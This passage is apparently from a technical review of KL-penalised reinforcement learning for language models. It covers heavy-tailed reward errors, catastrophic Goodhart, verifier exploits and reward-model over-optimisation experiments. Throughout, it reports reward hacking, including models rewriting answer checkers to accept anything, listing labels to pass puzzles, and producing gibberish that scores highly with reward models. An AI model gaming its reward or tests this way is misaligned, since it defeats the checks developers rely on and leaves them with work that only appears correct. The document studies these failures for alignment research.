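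Kwa and colleagues apply Theorem 3 to the proxy reward and Theorem 2 to the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL goes to zero and their true reward ends up no higher than the initial policy's. For example, the policy at $t = 10{,}000$ gains 20 in proxy reward, but if the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it gains at most 0.15 in true reward.

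This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart because optimisation has achieved nothing. The term does not imply that the responses are harmful, and in this example 999 out of 1,000 are distributed almost exactly as before. But harm can also be heavy-tailed. If a few very rare responses do enormous damage, Theorem 1 applies to the damage, and a low KL does not limit its average. When true reward and error are both heavy-tailed, the outcome "could be anything", according to a reply to a reader of the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, because KL hardly restricts the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity.

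None of this requires the error to be independent of the true reward. Theorem 4, the paper's positive result, does. It assumes that $X$ and $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, that $V$ has no upper limit, and that $U$ has a continuous distribution. Then the true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The reason is that $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta} e^{X/\beta}$, so with independence the optimum reweights $V$ as if there were no error. If $V$ and $X$ are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the optimum at β = 0.5 raises the true reward by 8 and the error by 2. (The limit also needs tails lighter than every exponential. With a tail of exactly $e^{-t}$, $Z$ is already infinite at β = 1.)

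Under these assumptions, where errors are light-tailed and independent of response quality, a weaker penalty always gives a higher true reward, so the penalty isn't needed. It also cannot stop the failure when errors are heavy-tailed. Any protection it gives must therefore come when errors are light-tailed but depend on response quality.

### Would training find such a policy?

The theorems prove that bad policies with low KL exist. They don't show that training will reach one, and in the worked example it probably would not. A response worth more than 10,000 appears once in 100 million samples from the initial policy, so a run that samples a million responses has about a 1% chance of drawing one near the start.

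If a run did find a huge reward, the objective would be higher the more often the policy earned it. A policy that always gives responses worth more than 1,000 has an average reward of 2,000 and a KL of 13.8 nats, so it scores about 1,999 at β = 0.1. The policy in the table that gives such responses once in 100 scores about 22. Kwa and colleagues describe their low-KL policies as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think reward and KL would more likely both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too.

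The forum post originally claimed that a policy shaped by extreme rewards could be impossible to tell from the initial one by watching its behaviour. Another reader objected that such rewards must appear during training if they are to shape the policy, and that developers could easily catch them as outliers. The authors accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". They remain concerned about future training methods that are better at optimising and too opaque for anyone to inspect the rewards.

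GRPO partly limits the effect of reward outliers because it rescales rewards within each group. In a group of 64, no response can have an advantage above about 8, however large its reward. An extreme outlier still does damage, because the other 63 responses all get an advantage close to −0.13, so the update barely favours the better ones over the worse ones.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO with a KL penalty on rewards they had deliberately made heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a proxy for the true reward. They raised the absolute value of each training reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a power of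 8, a reward of 2 becomes 256 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. As the policy moved away from the initial one, the training reward generally kept rising, but the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. This pattern was clearer at higher powers.

Heavy tails can therefore make training with a KL penalty go wrong even in GRPO. However, the collapse came as KL grew, which is the familiar pattern of over-optimisation, not the vanishing-KL policy described in the theorem. The stand-in for the true reward was also a learned model with its own errors.

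### Capping the KL or squashing the reward

Kwa and colleagues argue that the failure described in the theorem can still occur if a developer fixes the KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or limits how much the reward can add to the objective.

With a cap on KL, Theorem 2 puts an upper limit on the true reward, which according to the paper probably ends up near its initial value. In the paper's toy model, an AI can adjust how good its honest responses are, how often it exploits and how severe each exploit is. More severe exploits raise the proxy reward but are rarer under the initial policy, so to stay under the cap the AI must either exploit less often or give up some quality. Once the proxy reward is large, giving up quality lowers it far less than exploiting less often does. In a worked example, exploits worth over a million each, used in one response per 100,000, add 20 to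 the mean proxy reward and use 0.00015 nats of KL. Using the same KL to improve honest quality adds at most 0.017 if quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. This is an argument about incentives, and the paper does not prove that training would follow them.

One experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. The proxy reward was a reward model's score, treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed error term based on how many times the word "the" appeared. The trainer adjusted β toward a KL target of 0.5 and did not clip rewards. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later the word filled its responses and the proxy reward passed one billion. Training could find this exploit gradually because the initial policy already used "the" often. According to the paper, clipping the rewards would have prevented the result,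 which also depends on the training settings.

The argument about squashing concerns an objective of the form $\sigma(\mathbb{E}[U]) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $\sigma$ is a function such as the sigmoid that never exceeds 1. The objective can approach 1, but never reach it, by combining a huge average reward with a KL near zero. A policy that improves without exploiting reward errors needs a substantial KL and loses β for every nat, so all the near-optimal policies have a true reward close to the initial one. This problem arises because $\sigma$ is applied to the average reward. If the trainer squashes the reward of each response before averaging, no response can earn a huge reward and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

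### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, with heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier. The Hill estimator, which infers the shape of a tail from the largest values in a sample, gave about 0.20 at the top of the tail but fluctuated lower down, whereas a clear power law would have given a stable positive number. The paper gives more weight to the result for Llama's text, because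 a chat model is a more realistic initial policy than a random token generator.

A sample of 16,000 reveals little about responses that occur once in a million. The authors therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs directly, with a method called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. After 1,000 iterations the best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text. But its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL of

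$$0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1340) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and would gain only $0.01 \times 2.57 \approx 0.026$ in mean reward. For the same KL, a policy could always answer with one of the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses by reward.

This is good evidence against that exploit, but weaker evidence that there are no others. The search maximised reward alone, without favouring sequences that Llama might plausibly write, so it could have missed a fluent exploit with a lower score but a much smaller KL divergence. It also could not cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, as the paper acknowledges. The tail measured was that of $U$, not of the error. The error could still be heavy-tailed if another heavy tail cancelled it in the sum, though the paper considers that unlikely.

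Later measurements mostly agree with theirs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tails of reward distributions closely follow a normal curve across various prompts and models, even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. *BEACON* (2025) found near-normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with occasional outliers on the low side, which give the policy nothing to exploit. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. The estimation methods have limits, however, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for catching their false positives.

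Optimizing for reward can still produce very high scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used RL without a KL penalty to produce nonsense that averaged up to 43.8 on a leading reward model, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

The shape of a tail also depends on the scale of the scores. Raising scores to the power of 8 preserves their ranking but can turn a light tail into a heavy one. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest scorer, uses only the ranking, so it chooses the same response before and after. A KL-penalised policy also depends on the size of the scores, so the change affects it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) accordingly uses an audit for best-of-N sampling that gives the same result however the scores are rescaled.

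### When errors depend on quality

The difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also matters without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also modelled optimisation as keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and raising that threshold. With independent errors and somewhat stricter conditions on the tails, the true reward of the kept responses returns to its initial average if the error is heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if the error is light-tailed. In simulations of best-of-N sampling with N up to 65,536, the true reward rose steadily when the error was normally distributed. With lognormal or moderately heavy power-law errors, it usually peaked at an N of about 100 to 1,000 and then declined.

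El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They found that when errors are normal, the proxy loses its correlation with the goal very slowly as selection tightens. When errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top scorers can turn negative. For such errors, they suggest selecting at least the top 14% of candidates when the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.99.

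Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a real grader's errors are unlikely to be independent of the true reward. They measured light-tailed errors, which should keep heavy optimisation from lowering the true reward if the errors are independent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that heavy optimisation against small reward models does lower it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors may not be independent, perhaps because responses with large errors have features that people dislike. They also don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

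*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) provides evidence that reward errors depend on correctness in reasoning tasks. It used reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more, so the highest-scoring responses can be mostly incorrect.

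A small example shows what this does to a policy with a KL penalty. Suppose half the initial responses are correct, with scores that are normal around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The incorrect half have scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Every tail is light. The optimal policy multiplies the initial odds of incorrect to correct responses by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{1.5^2 - 1^2}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

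The share of correct responses peaks at 60% at β = 1.25, where the KL is half a nat. It falls back to 50% at β = 0.625 and to 7% at β = 0.33, where the KL is about 10 nats. A moderate penalty works better here than a weak or extremely strong one. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same kind of curve when they asked people to judge summaries, and it can occur without heavy-tailed reward errors.

The effect of selection depends heavily on how the goal and the reward error are related. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that if the two are jointly normal, the goal still rises under selection even when they are correlated, provided the goal's variance exceeds the error's. In another example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's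 tail is lighter. They model selection with a threshold rather than KL, so these results are only a warning for penalised training.

### Which reasoning rewards are exposed

Kwa and colleagues state that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. By Pinsker's inequality, if all rewards lie within a range of width $B$, a KL of $K$ nats can change the mean reward by at most $B\sqrt{K/2}$. At 0.01 nats, the mean of an accept/reject reward can rise by at most 0.07, and that of a judge's score from 0 to 9 by at most 0.64. Such verifiers therefore rule out rare exploits with enormous rewards, but they do not change the odds between accepted exploits and correct answers. Some papers use "heavy tail" in a different sense for bounded rewards. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), where the maximum reward is 1, it means that many responses score close to 1.

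Rewards in reasoning RL can still be unbounded. Many reward models output an unrestricted number, and summing scores over reasoning steps lets the total grow with the number of steps. Rewards based on measured outcomes can even be heavy-tailed. Suppose a coding task's reward is proportional to the program's speedup, and so inversely proportional to its running time. A program that skips the work can bring that time close to zero. If very short times are about as common as slightly longer ones, the probability of a reward above $t$ falls only as $1/t$.

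Clipping a heavy-tailed reward removes the tail but also removes information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where profits are the true goal and are themselves heavy-tailed. An agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one. They also mention Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1. Changing the scale need not do harm there, because the score was not the true goal.

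## Do training runs behave as the formula for the optimum predicts?

Some training runs behave as the formula predicts, but many do not. If an exploit and a correct answer earn the same reward, the formula predicts that a policy trained with a KL penalty will keep the initial odds between them. This assumes that each prompt is optimised perfectly and separately. Real runs take a few hundred or a few thousand gradient steps, use one set of weights for every prompt, and give the penalty a small weight or none. In experiments, such runs have almost eliminated an exploit, left its share unchanged, or made it the model's usual answer.

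### Drift on a single prompt

Take the earlier example, where the initial policy gives a correct answer 2% of the time, an exploit 1% of the time and a rejected response the other 97%. Suppose that the policy has one adjustable parameter for each of these outcomes, and that training follows the reward gradient in tiny steps with no KL penalty. Li and colleagues show that the odds between two accepted responses, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, then change at the rate

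$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - V),$$

where $V$ is the pass rate. The more common response pulls ahead because the trainer samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. In the example, the odds of a correct answer against the exploit rise from 2 to 1 at the start to 6 to 1 at a pass rate of 50%, and to 50 to 1 at 99%. Had the exploit started out twice as common as the correct answer, it would have pulled ahead in the same way.

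A KL penalty opposes this drift, and with enough steps it would restore the initial odds. A run that stops early or uses a very small β keeps some of it. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, can also let an exploit overtake a correct answer that was more likely, which the equation above rules out.

In GRPO the strength of the penalty also changes during the run, because GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ but does not rescale the KL term. For an accept/reject reward with pass rate $V$, $\sigma$ is about $\sqrt{V(1-V)}$, so the penalty's effective weight relative to the raw reward is about $\beta\sigma$. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, this weight is 0.02 when half the responses pass and 0.004 when 1% or 99% do. If every response in a group passes, all the advantages are zero and only the penalty acts on that prompt.

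At an effective β of 0.02, the formula multiplies the odds of an accepted response against a rejected one by $e^{50}$, enough for an exploit with an initial probability of one in $10^{20}$ to dominate. In practice, such an exploit stays rare because the trainer never samples it.

### Drift between prompts

When prompts share weights, an update on one prompt changes the responses to others. Li and colleagues start from a known identity for tiny gradient steps on the reward alone, with $N$ prompts:

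$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x'} \mathrm{Cov}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[r(x', y'),\, K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big].$$

The coupling $K$ is the dot product of the gradients of two log-probabilities. It is positive when a change in the weights that makes $y'$ more likely on prompt $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on prompt $x$. If every prompt had its own weights, $K$ would be zero between different prompts.

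Now suppose the model gives the same wrong answer equally often on all prompts, with equal coupling between them, and a fraction $u$ of the prompts accept it. The answer's advantage is $1 - V$ on a prompt that accepts it and $-V$ on a prompt that rejects it. The net push is

$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V.$$

Shared weights therefore spread the wrong answer while the fraction $u$ of prompts that accept it exceeds the pass rate, and suppress it once the pass rate is higher. An exploit that works on 60% of prompts becomes more common while the pass rate is 44% and less common once the pass rate exceeds 60%. If an exploit works on only one prompt in 64, updates from nearly every other prompt where the model tries it make it less likely. When the model gives the answer more often on some prompts than others, Li and colleagues replace $u$ with a share that weights each prompt by how often the answer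 appears there and how strong the coupling is.

One experiment tested the mechanism on a problem small enough that the probability of every response could be computed exactly. The prompts were the 64 products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible responses were the 100 two-digit strings. The policy was a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right product and one designated wrong string, the exploit. This kept the verifier's error rate fixed while the experimenters varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string. Supervised training gave the initial policy an accuracy of 44% and taught it to produce the exploits occasionally. Averaged across prompts, exploits made up 12.8% of its accepted responses. RL then ran for 400 steps without a KL penalty, with ten random seeds per condition.

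When only one prompt accepted each wrong string, the exploit share fell to 0.025. When all 64 prompts accepted the same string, it ended at a mean of 0.160, and accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. These figures come from the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier's reward within 0.001 of the best, because a developer could apply that rule without correct labels. The standard error on 0.160 is 0.050, and the ten runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median, 0.11, is below the initial share, so the experiment doesn't show that training amplifies a universal exploit at this learning rate, though it clearly does at other settings.

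| Training method and learning rate | Change in exploit share, one prompt accepts | Change in exploit share, all prompts accept |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with groups of 8, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

In every row, the exploit ends with a larger share when more prompts accept it. Whether its share rises or falls from the initial value depends on the step size, so a different step size could have reversed the conclusion drawn from a single published run.

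To check that sharing weights causes the difference, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer and trained each copy on that prompt alone. The exploit share then rose by only 0.002 for each doubling of the number of accepting prompts, compared with 0.021 with shared weights. When the exploit was universal, the separate copies reduced its share by 0.09 and reached 96% accuracy. In another control, the initial model produced one wrong string about equally often on every prompt, and the experimenters varied only which prompts accepted it. Shared weights suppressed the string more than separate parameters did in all six conditions where at least some prompts rejected it.

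These results show a drawback of the KL penalty that the formula alone doesn't. With an exploit that only one prompt accepts, training without the penalty cut the exploit share by 0.104, but raising β to 0.3 kept the share at its initial value and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. Holding the policy to its initial mix of exploits and correct answers helps only if training would otherwise make that mix worse.

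### Which errors to fix first

The same mechanism affects which verifier errors are worth fixing. Li and colleagues built an initial policy that produced two kinds of exploit, a wrong string that the verifier accepted for every prompt and a different wrong string for each prompt. One patch to the verifier removed the universal exploit and another removed all 64 prompt-specific ones. Each patch removed 64 accepted pairs of prompt and wrong answer, so the two would score the same in an audit that counts errors.

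After training at a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 99% with the universal exploit removed and 91% with the individual ones removed, a gap of 8 points. At 0.003 the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt had a gap of 6 points. If the effects are additive, sharing weights therefore accounts for about 32 points at the higher rate and about 2 at the lower rate, where the interval includes zero. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in all the shared-weight runs, so a developer watching it would have seen nothing wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that even the complete record of an RLVR run gives no advantage in detecting errors the verifier accepts.

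The setting differs greatly from a language model. Responses have two digits, so a shared error means an identical string, whereas a reasoning model might repeat a bad strategy in different words. The policy also learned its exploits from contaminated supervised data rather than discovering them. The $u - V$ rule covers only one channel of influence between prompts, and the other channels are about as large. The rule correctly predicted the direction of drift for 93% of condition averages but only 70% of individual prompts.

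### Random errors and the reversal of learning

An exploit that a verifier always accepts is a systematic error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study random errors, where the verifier sometimes gives the wrong verdict by chance. They group the responses to a prompt into correct and incorrect ones and let $p$ be the probability of an incorrect one. The verifier accepts correct responses at the true-positive rate (TPR) and incorrect ones at the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference, Youden's index, is

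$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

In GRPO a correct response has an expected advantage that is $J/\sigma$ higher than an incorrect one's. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and no KL penalty, this gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2.$$

The equation resembles the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which types with above-average fitness spread and the rest decline. If $J$ is positive, incorrect responses die out. If it is zero, they neither grow nor shrink on average, and if it is negative, they replace the correct ones. Noise that leaves $J$ positive doesn't change the outcome but slows learning, so a run at $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps. If there are several kinds of correct response, the one most common at the start replaces the others, as in the single-prompt example above.

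Rad and colleagues tested this with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 10,000 Python problems, reversing the test suite's verdicts at random. The initial model solved about 13% of held-out problems. After 1,410 training steps, the model solved 20.8% with no added noise, 18.6% at $J = 0.7$, 13.4% at $J = 0$ and 0.16% at $J = -0.1$. These results support the predicted reversal at $J = 0$. They don't show whether noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training, because the runs stopped while the accuracies were still far apart. Accuracy also depended on the kind of verifier error. At $J = 0.3$, the model solved 16.0% when the verifier only rejected correct programs and 14.6% when it only accepted wrong ones.

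In a theoretical section on KL regularisation, Rad and colleagues add a pull toward the initial probability of an incorrect response, and training then settles where this pull balances the reward. Incorrect responses are rarer there than in the initial policy if $J$ is positive, and more common if $J$ is negative. The formula for the optimum gives the same result, since it multiplies the odds of an incorrect response by $e^{-J/\beta}$. At $J = -0.1$, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers this factor from 2.7 to 1.1, but no β brings it below 1. The penalty can therefore stop a misleading verifier from causing a collapse, but it can't make the verifier informative. Rad and colleagues did not test this analysis, as all their training runs had β = 0.

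They advise developers to measure $J$ early, but a single early measurement can mislead when some errors are systematic. In the example with 2% correct answers and 1% exploits, the verifier accepts about 1% of the initial policy's incorrect responses, so $J$ is 0.99. At the optimum for β = 0.2, most of the ordinary mistakes are gone, the verifier accepts 60% of the remaining incorrect responses, and $J$ is 0.40. At β = 0.1, $J$ is 0.004 because nearly every remaining incorrect response is an exploit. The equation allows for this drop, but an audit of the initial policy would not predict it.

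### Does RL inherit exploits or amplify them?

Li and colleagues see two conflicting accounts in earlier work. In one, RLVR mostly keeps the exploits that the initial policy already had, and in the other it makes them much more common.

The most detailed evidence for inheritance comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. One set of runs earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other by passing about 105 extra tests per problem instead. Both sets used GRPO without a KL penalty, with five seeds and 400 steps.

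In the runs with the original tests, 14.5% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Before training, Zhang had drawn 16 programs per problem from the initial model and measured how often those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. These failure rates predicted well which problems would produce rewarded errors during training (rank correlation 0.80). Untrained models already gave the characteristic wrong outputs too, at or above the trained rate on 9 of the 11 problems where Zhang compared them. Two other model families trained for 800 steps showed no detectable growth in the failure rate, although for one of them the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

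The extra tests are also flawed, and an audit of all 2,821 rewarded errors found that about 48% were real bugs. Training on the weaker tests lowered accuracy on new problems by 0.2 percentage points, and Zhang's upper bound on the drop was 0.75 points. $J$ was well above zero in these runs, so the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts that the errors should disappear, but they declined slightly in one of the three model families and persisted in the other two. Zhang acknowledges that the small models and short runs limit how far the result extends.

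The strongest evidence for amplification comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Models received an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks the answer, and they could edit both. They could earn full reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target number, or rewriting the checker to accept anything. When eight off-the-shelf models went straight into RL, two learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and, before RL, trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% cheated. These models still almost never cheated at the start of RL, but two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended up cheating in over 96% of responses. The smaller models with the same preparation stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

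Preserved odds can't explain the whole result. With an accept/reject reward, the formula never makes a correct answer less common than it was at the start, whatever the value of β, but some of the models in Countdown-Code produced correct solutions less often as they learned to cheat. Training must have done something other than filter the initial responses, and shared weights are a plausible cause. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports the same rapid turn to cheating in this environment after training on demonstrations, 10% of which cheated.

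The train puzzles of Helff and colleagues are a less clear case. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One verifier checked the labels alone, while the other renamed every train and car before checking, so that a list of labels would fail and a general rule would pass. With the labels-only verifier, the model's scores under the two checks agreed until about step 250. Then the labels-only score kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

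This shows that the weaker verifier caused the exploit to spread, but the spread may still be consistent with preserved odds. The released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model solved only 1% of the medium puzzles and none of the hard ones. When almost no responses are correct, even a rare exploit can come to make up most of the accepted ones. Longer training may also matter. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model never listed labels to pass in 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same set-up but more RL, did so in 13.

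Li and colleagues suggest that the two accounts describe exploits that work on different numbers of problems. Each wrong program in Zhang's study passed the tests of one particular problem, whereas a rewritten checker works on every puzzle in Countdown-Code, and listing the labels works on every train puzzle. In Li and colleagues' small model, shared weights suppress exploits specific to one problem and can amplify those that work across problems.

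The match is incomplete. Zhang found that accepted errors kept their share of rewards, which we would expect to fall based on the small model. The studies also differ in model size, training length and pre-RL data. Nobody has estimated, for any of these language models, what share of an exploit's probability falls on prompts where it is accepted. Zhang has released the responses from the training runs, and Li and colleagues propose starting with those.

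## What happens in experiments when the penalty is switched on or off?

The effect of a KL penalty varies greatly with the grader. In one experiment with a weak judge, a model trained with the penalty solved more than half of its test problems, while one trained without it solved almost none. With a rule-based verifier on the same problems, the same penalty left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered another's. In other experiments, models over-optimised a reward model, a larger judge and a flawed set of tests about as readily with the penalty as without it.

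### Reward models and early stopping

Studying over-optimisation requires measuring the true reward many times, and human comparisons are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then used PPO to train GPT-3 policies against a proxy, and could measure both the proxy and gold scores throughout training.

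As the policy moved away from its initial version, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy reward model. (The curve probably fails very close to $d = 0$.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, which is a KL of $e^{2(a/b-1)}$ nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so their peaks came later. The position of the peak is very sensitive to these numbers. If $a$ is three times $b$, it comes at about 55 nats, but if a better reward model makes $b$ 10% smaller, it comes at about 106.

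Gao and colleagues compared runs with different KL penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL from the initial policy, they found no measurable difference in gold score between runs with a large penalty, a small one or none. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier in training.

That is why they likened the penalty to early stopping. Without a penalty, the KL from the initial policy grows throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps, so choosing when to stop amounts to choosing a KL. With a penalty, the KL grows more slowly and levels off where the penalty balances the reward. If the gold score depends only on KL, stopping an unpenalised run at that same KL would give a model with the same gold score.

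To stop at the right step or choose the right β, a developer has to measure the true reward and find its peak. The penalty's practical advantage is that a run left going too long doesn't drift much farther. But a β that suits one reward model will hold the policy short of another's peak or let it go well past, because the peaks lie at such different KLs.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL compared with unpenalised runs. Theory predicts this, because a policy with the same KL as the penalised optimum but a higher proxy score would beat that optimum on the penalised objective. The gold score did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two scores widened. A developer who judged the penalty by the proxy score would have thought that it helped. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

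They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. Their unpenalised runs still used PPO's clipping, which seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a penalty to a method that already limits changes to the policy.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports a gain that early stopping did not provide. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, compared pairs of responses from the initial policy, and a reward model learned from its choices. The researchers used 86,016 pairs for the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters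 and 43,008 for the one with 3 billion. After RL, GPT-4.1-Nano compared each trained model's responses with reference responses, and the researchers reported how often the trained model's response won.

They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. They also tuned β separately for each model size, trying five values from 0.03 to 0.15 for the two smaller models and two values for the largest. The smallest model won 12.8% of comparisons without a penalty, the same as before RL, and 16.9% with it. The middle model's win rate rose from 20.6% before RL to 21.7% without the penalty and 27.6% with it. The largest model's rose from 26.3% to 44.2% without the penalty and 52.8% with it.

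The penalty helped even runs that already stopped early, which suggests it is more than a substitute for early stopping. These results may differ from OpenAI's partly because Ackermann and colleagues took a single gradient step on each batch of samples, so clipping had no effect and their unpenalised runs lacked the restraint that PPO gave OpenAI's. They also used a variant of GRPO that does not divide the reward by the group's standard deviation, so a large reward from a flawed reward model has its full effect on the update.

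The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers repeated the procedure for the middle model three times, each with a new initial policy and a new reward model, and the penalised model won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons. That spread is about twice the gain from the penalty in the reported run. They also tuned β for the penalised arm, while the unpenalised arm has no such setting. And because GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the result, an exploit of its biases would have counted as an improvement.

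### Judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the gold-model design to judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores to give a score without reasoning first. Training raised the largest judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 42 to 88, where 100 is perfect agreement.

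Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B against the 14-billion-parameter judge. The reward was the judge's average score, weighted by the probability it assigned to each score from 0 to 9. They compared penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' responses to held-out instructions. All five settings led to similar exploitation, in which the policy's score from its training judge rose while its score from gpt-oss-120b fell. Even with weights above 0.01, the policies earned high scores from the training judge. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of their main experiments and note that their finding agrees with the result of Gao and colleagues.

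In those main experiments, a larger judge helped little by itself. Without a penalty, policies trained against larger judges reached a higher peak and began to decline later, but every policy was severely exploiting its judge by the end of training. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge.

The sweep leaves open whether a weight above 0.1, the largest tested, would work. Suppose the judge gives an exploit 9 and a good honest answer 7, and scores within a group have a standard deviation of 1. At a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's frequency relative to honest answers by e^20, or about 485 million, so the exploit becomes more common than honest answers unless it started at least that many times rarer. Holding back an exploit that started a thousand times rarer would require a weight of about 0.29, nearly three times as large. That weight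 would also slow honest improvement, and nobody has tested whether the tradeoff would be worthwhile for this judge.

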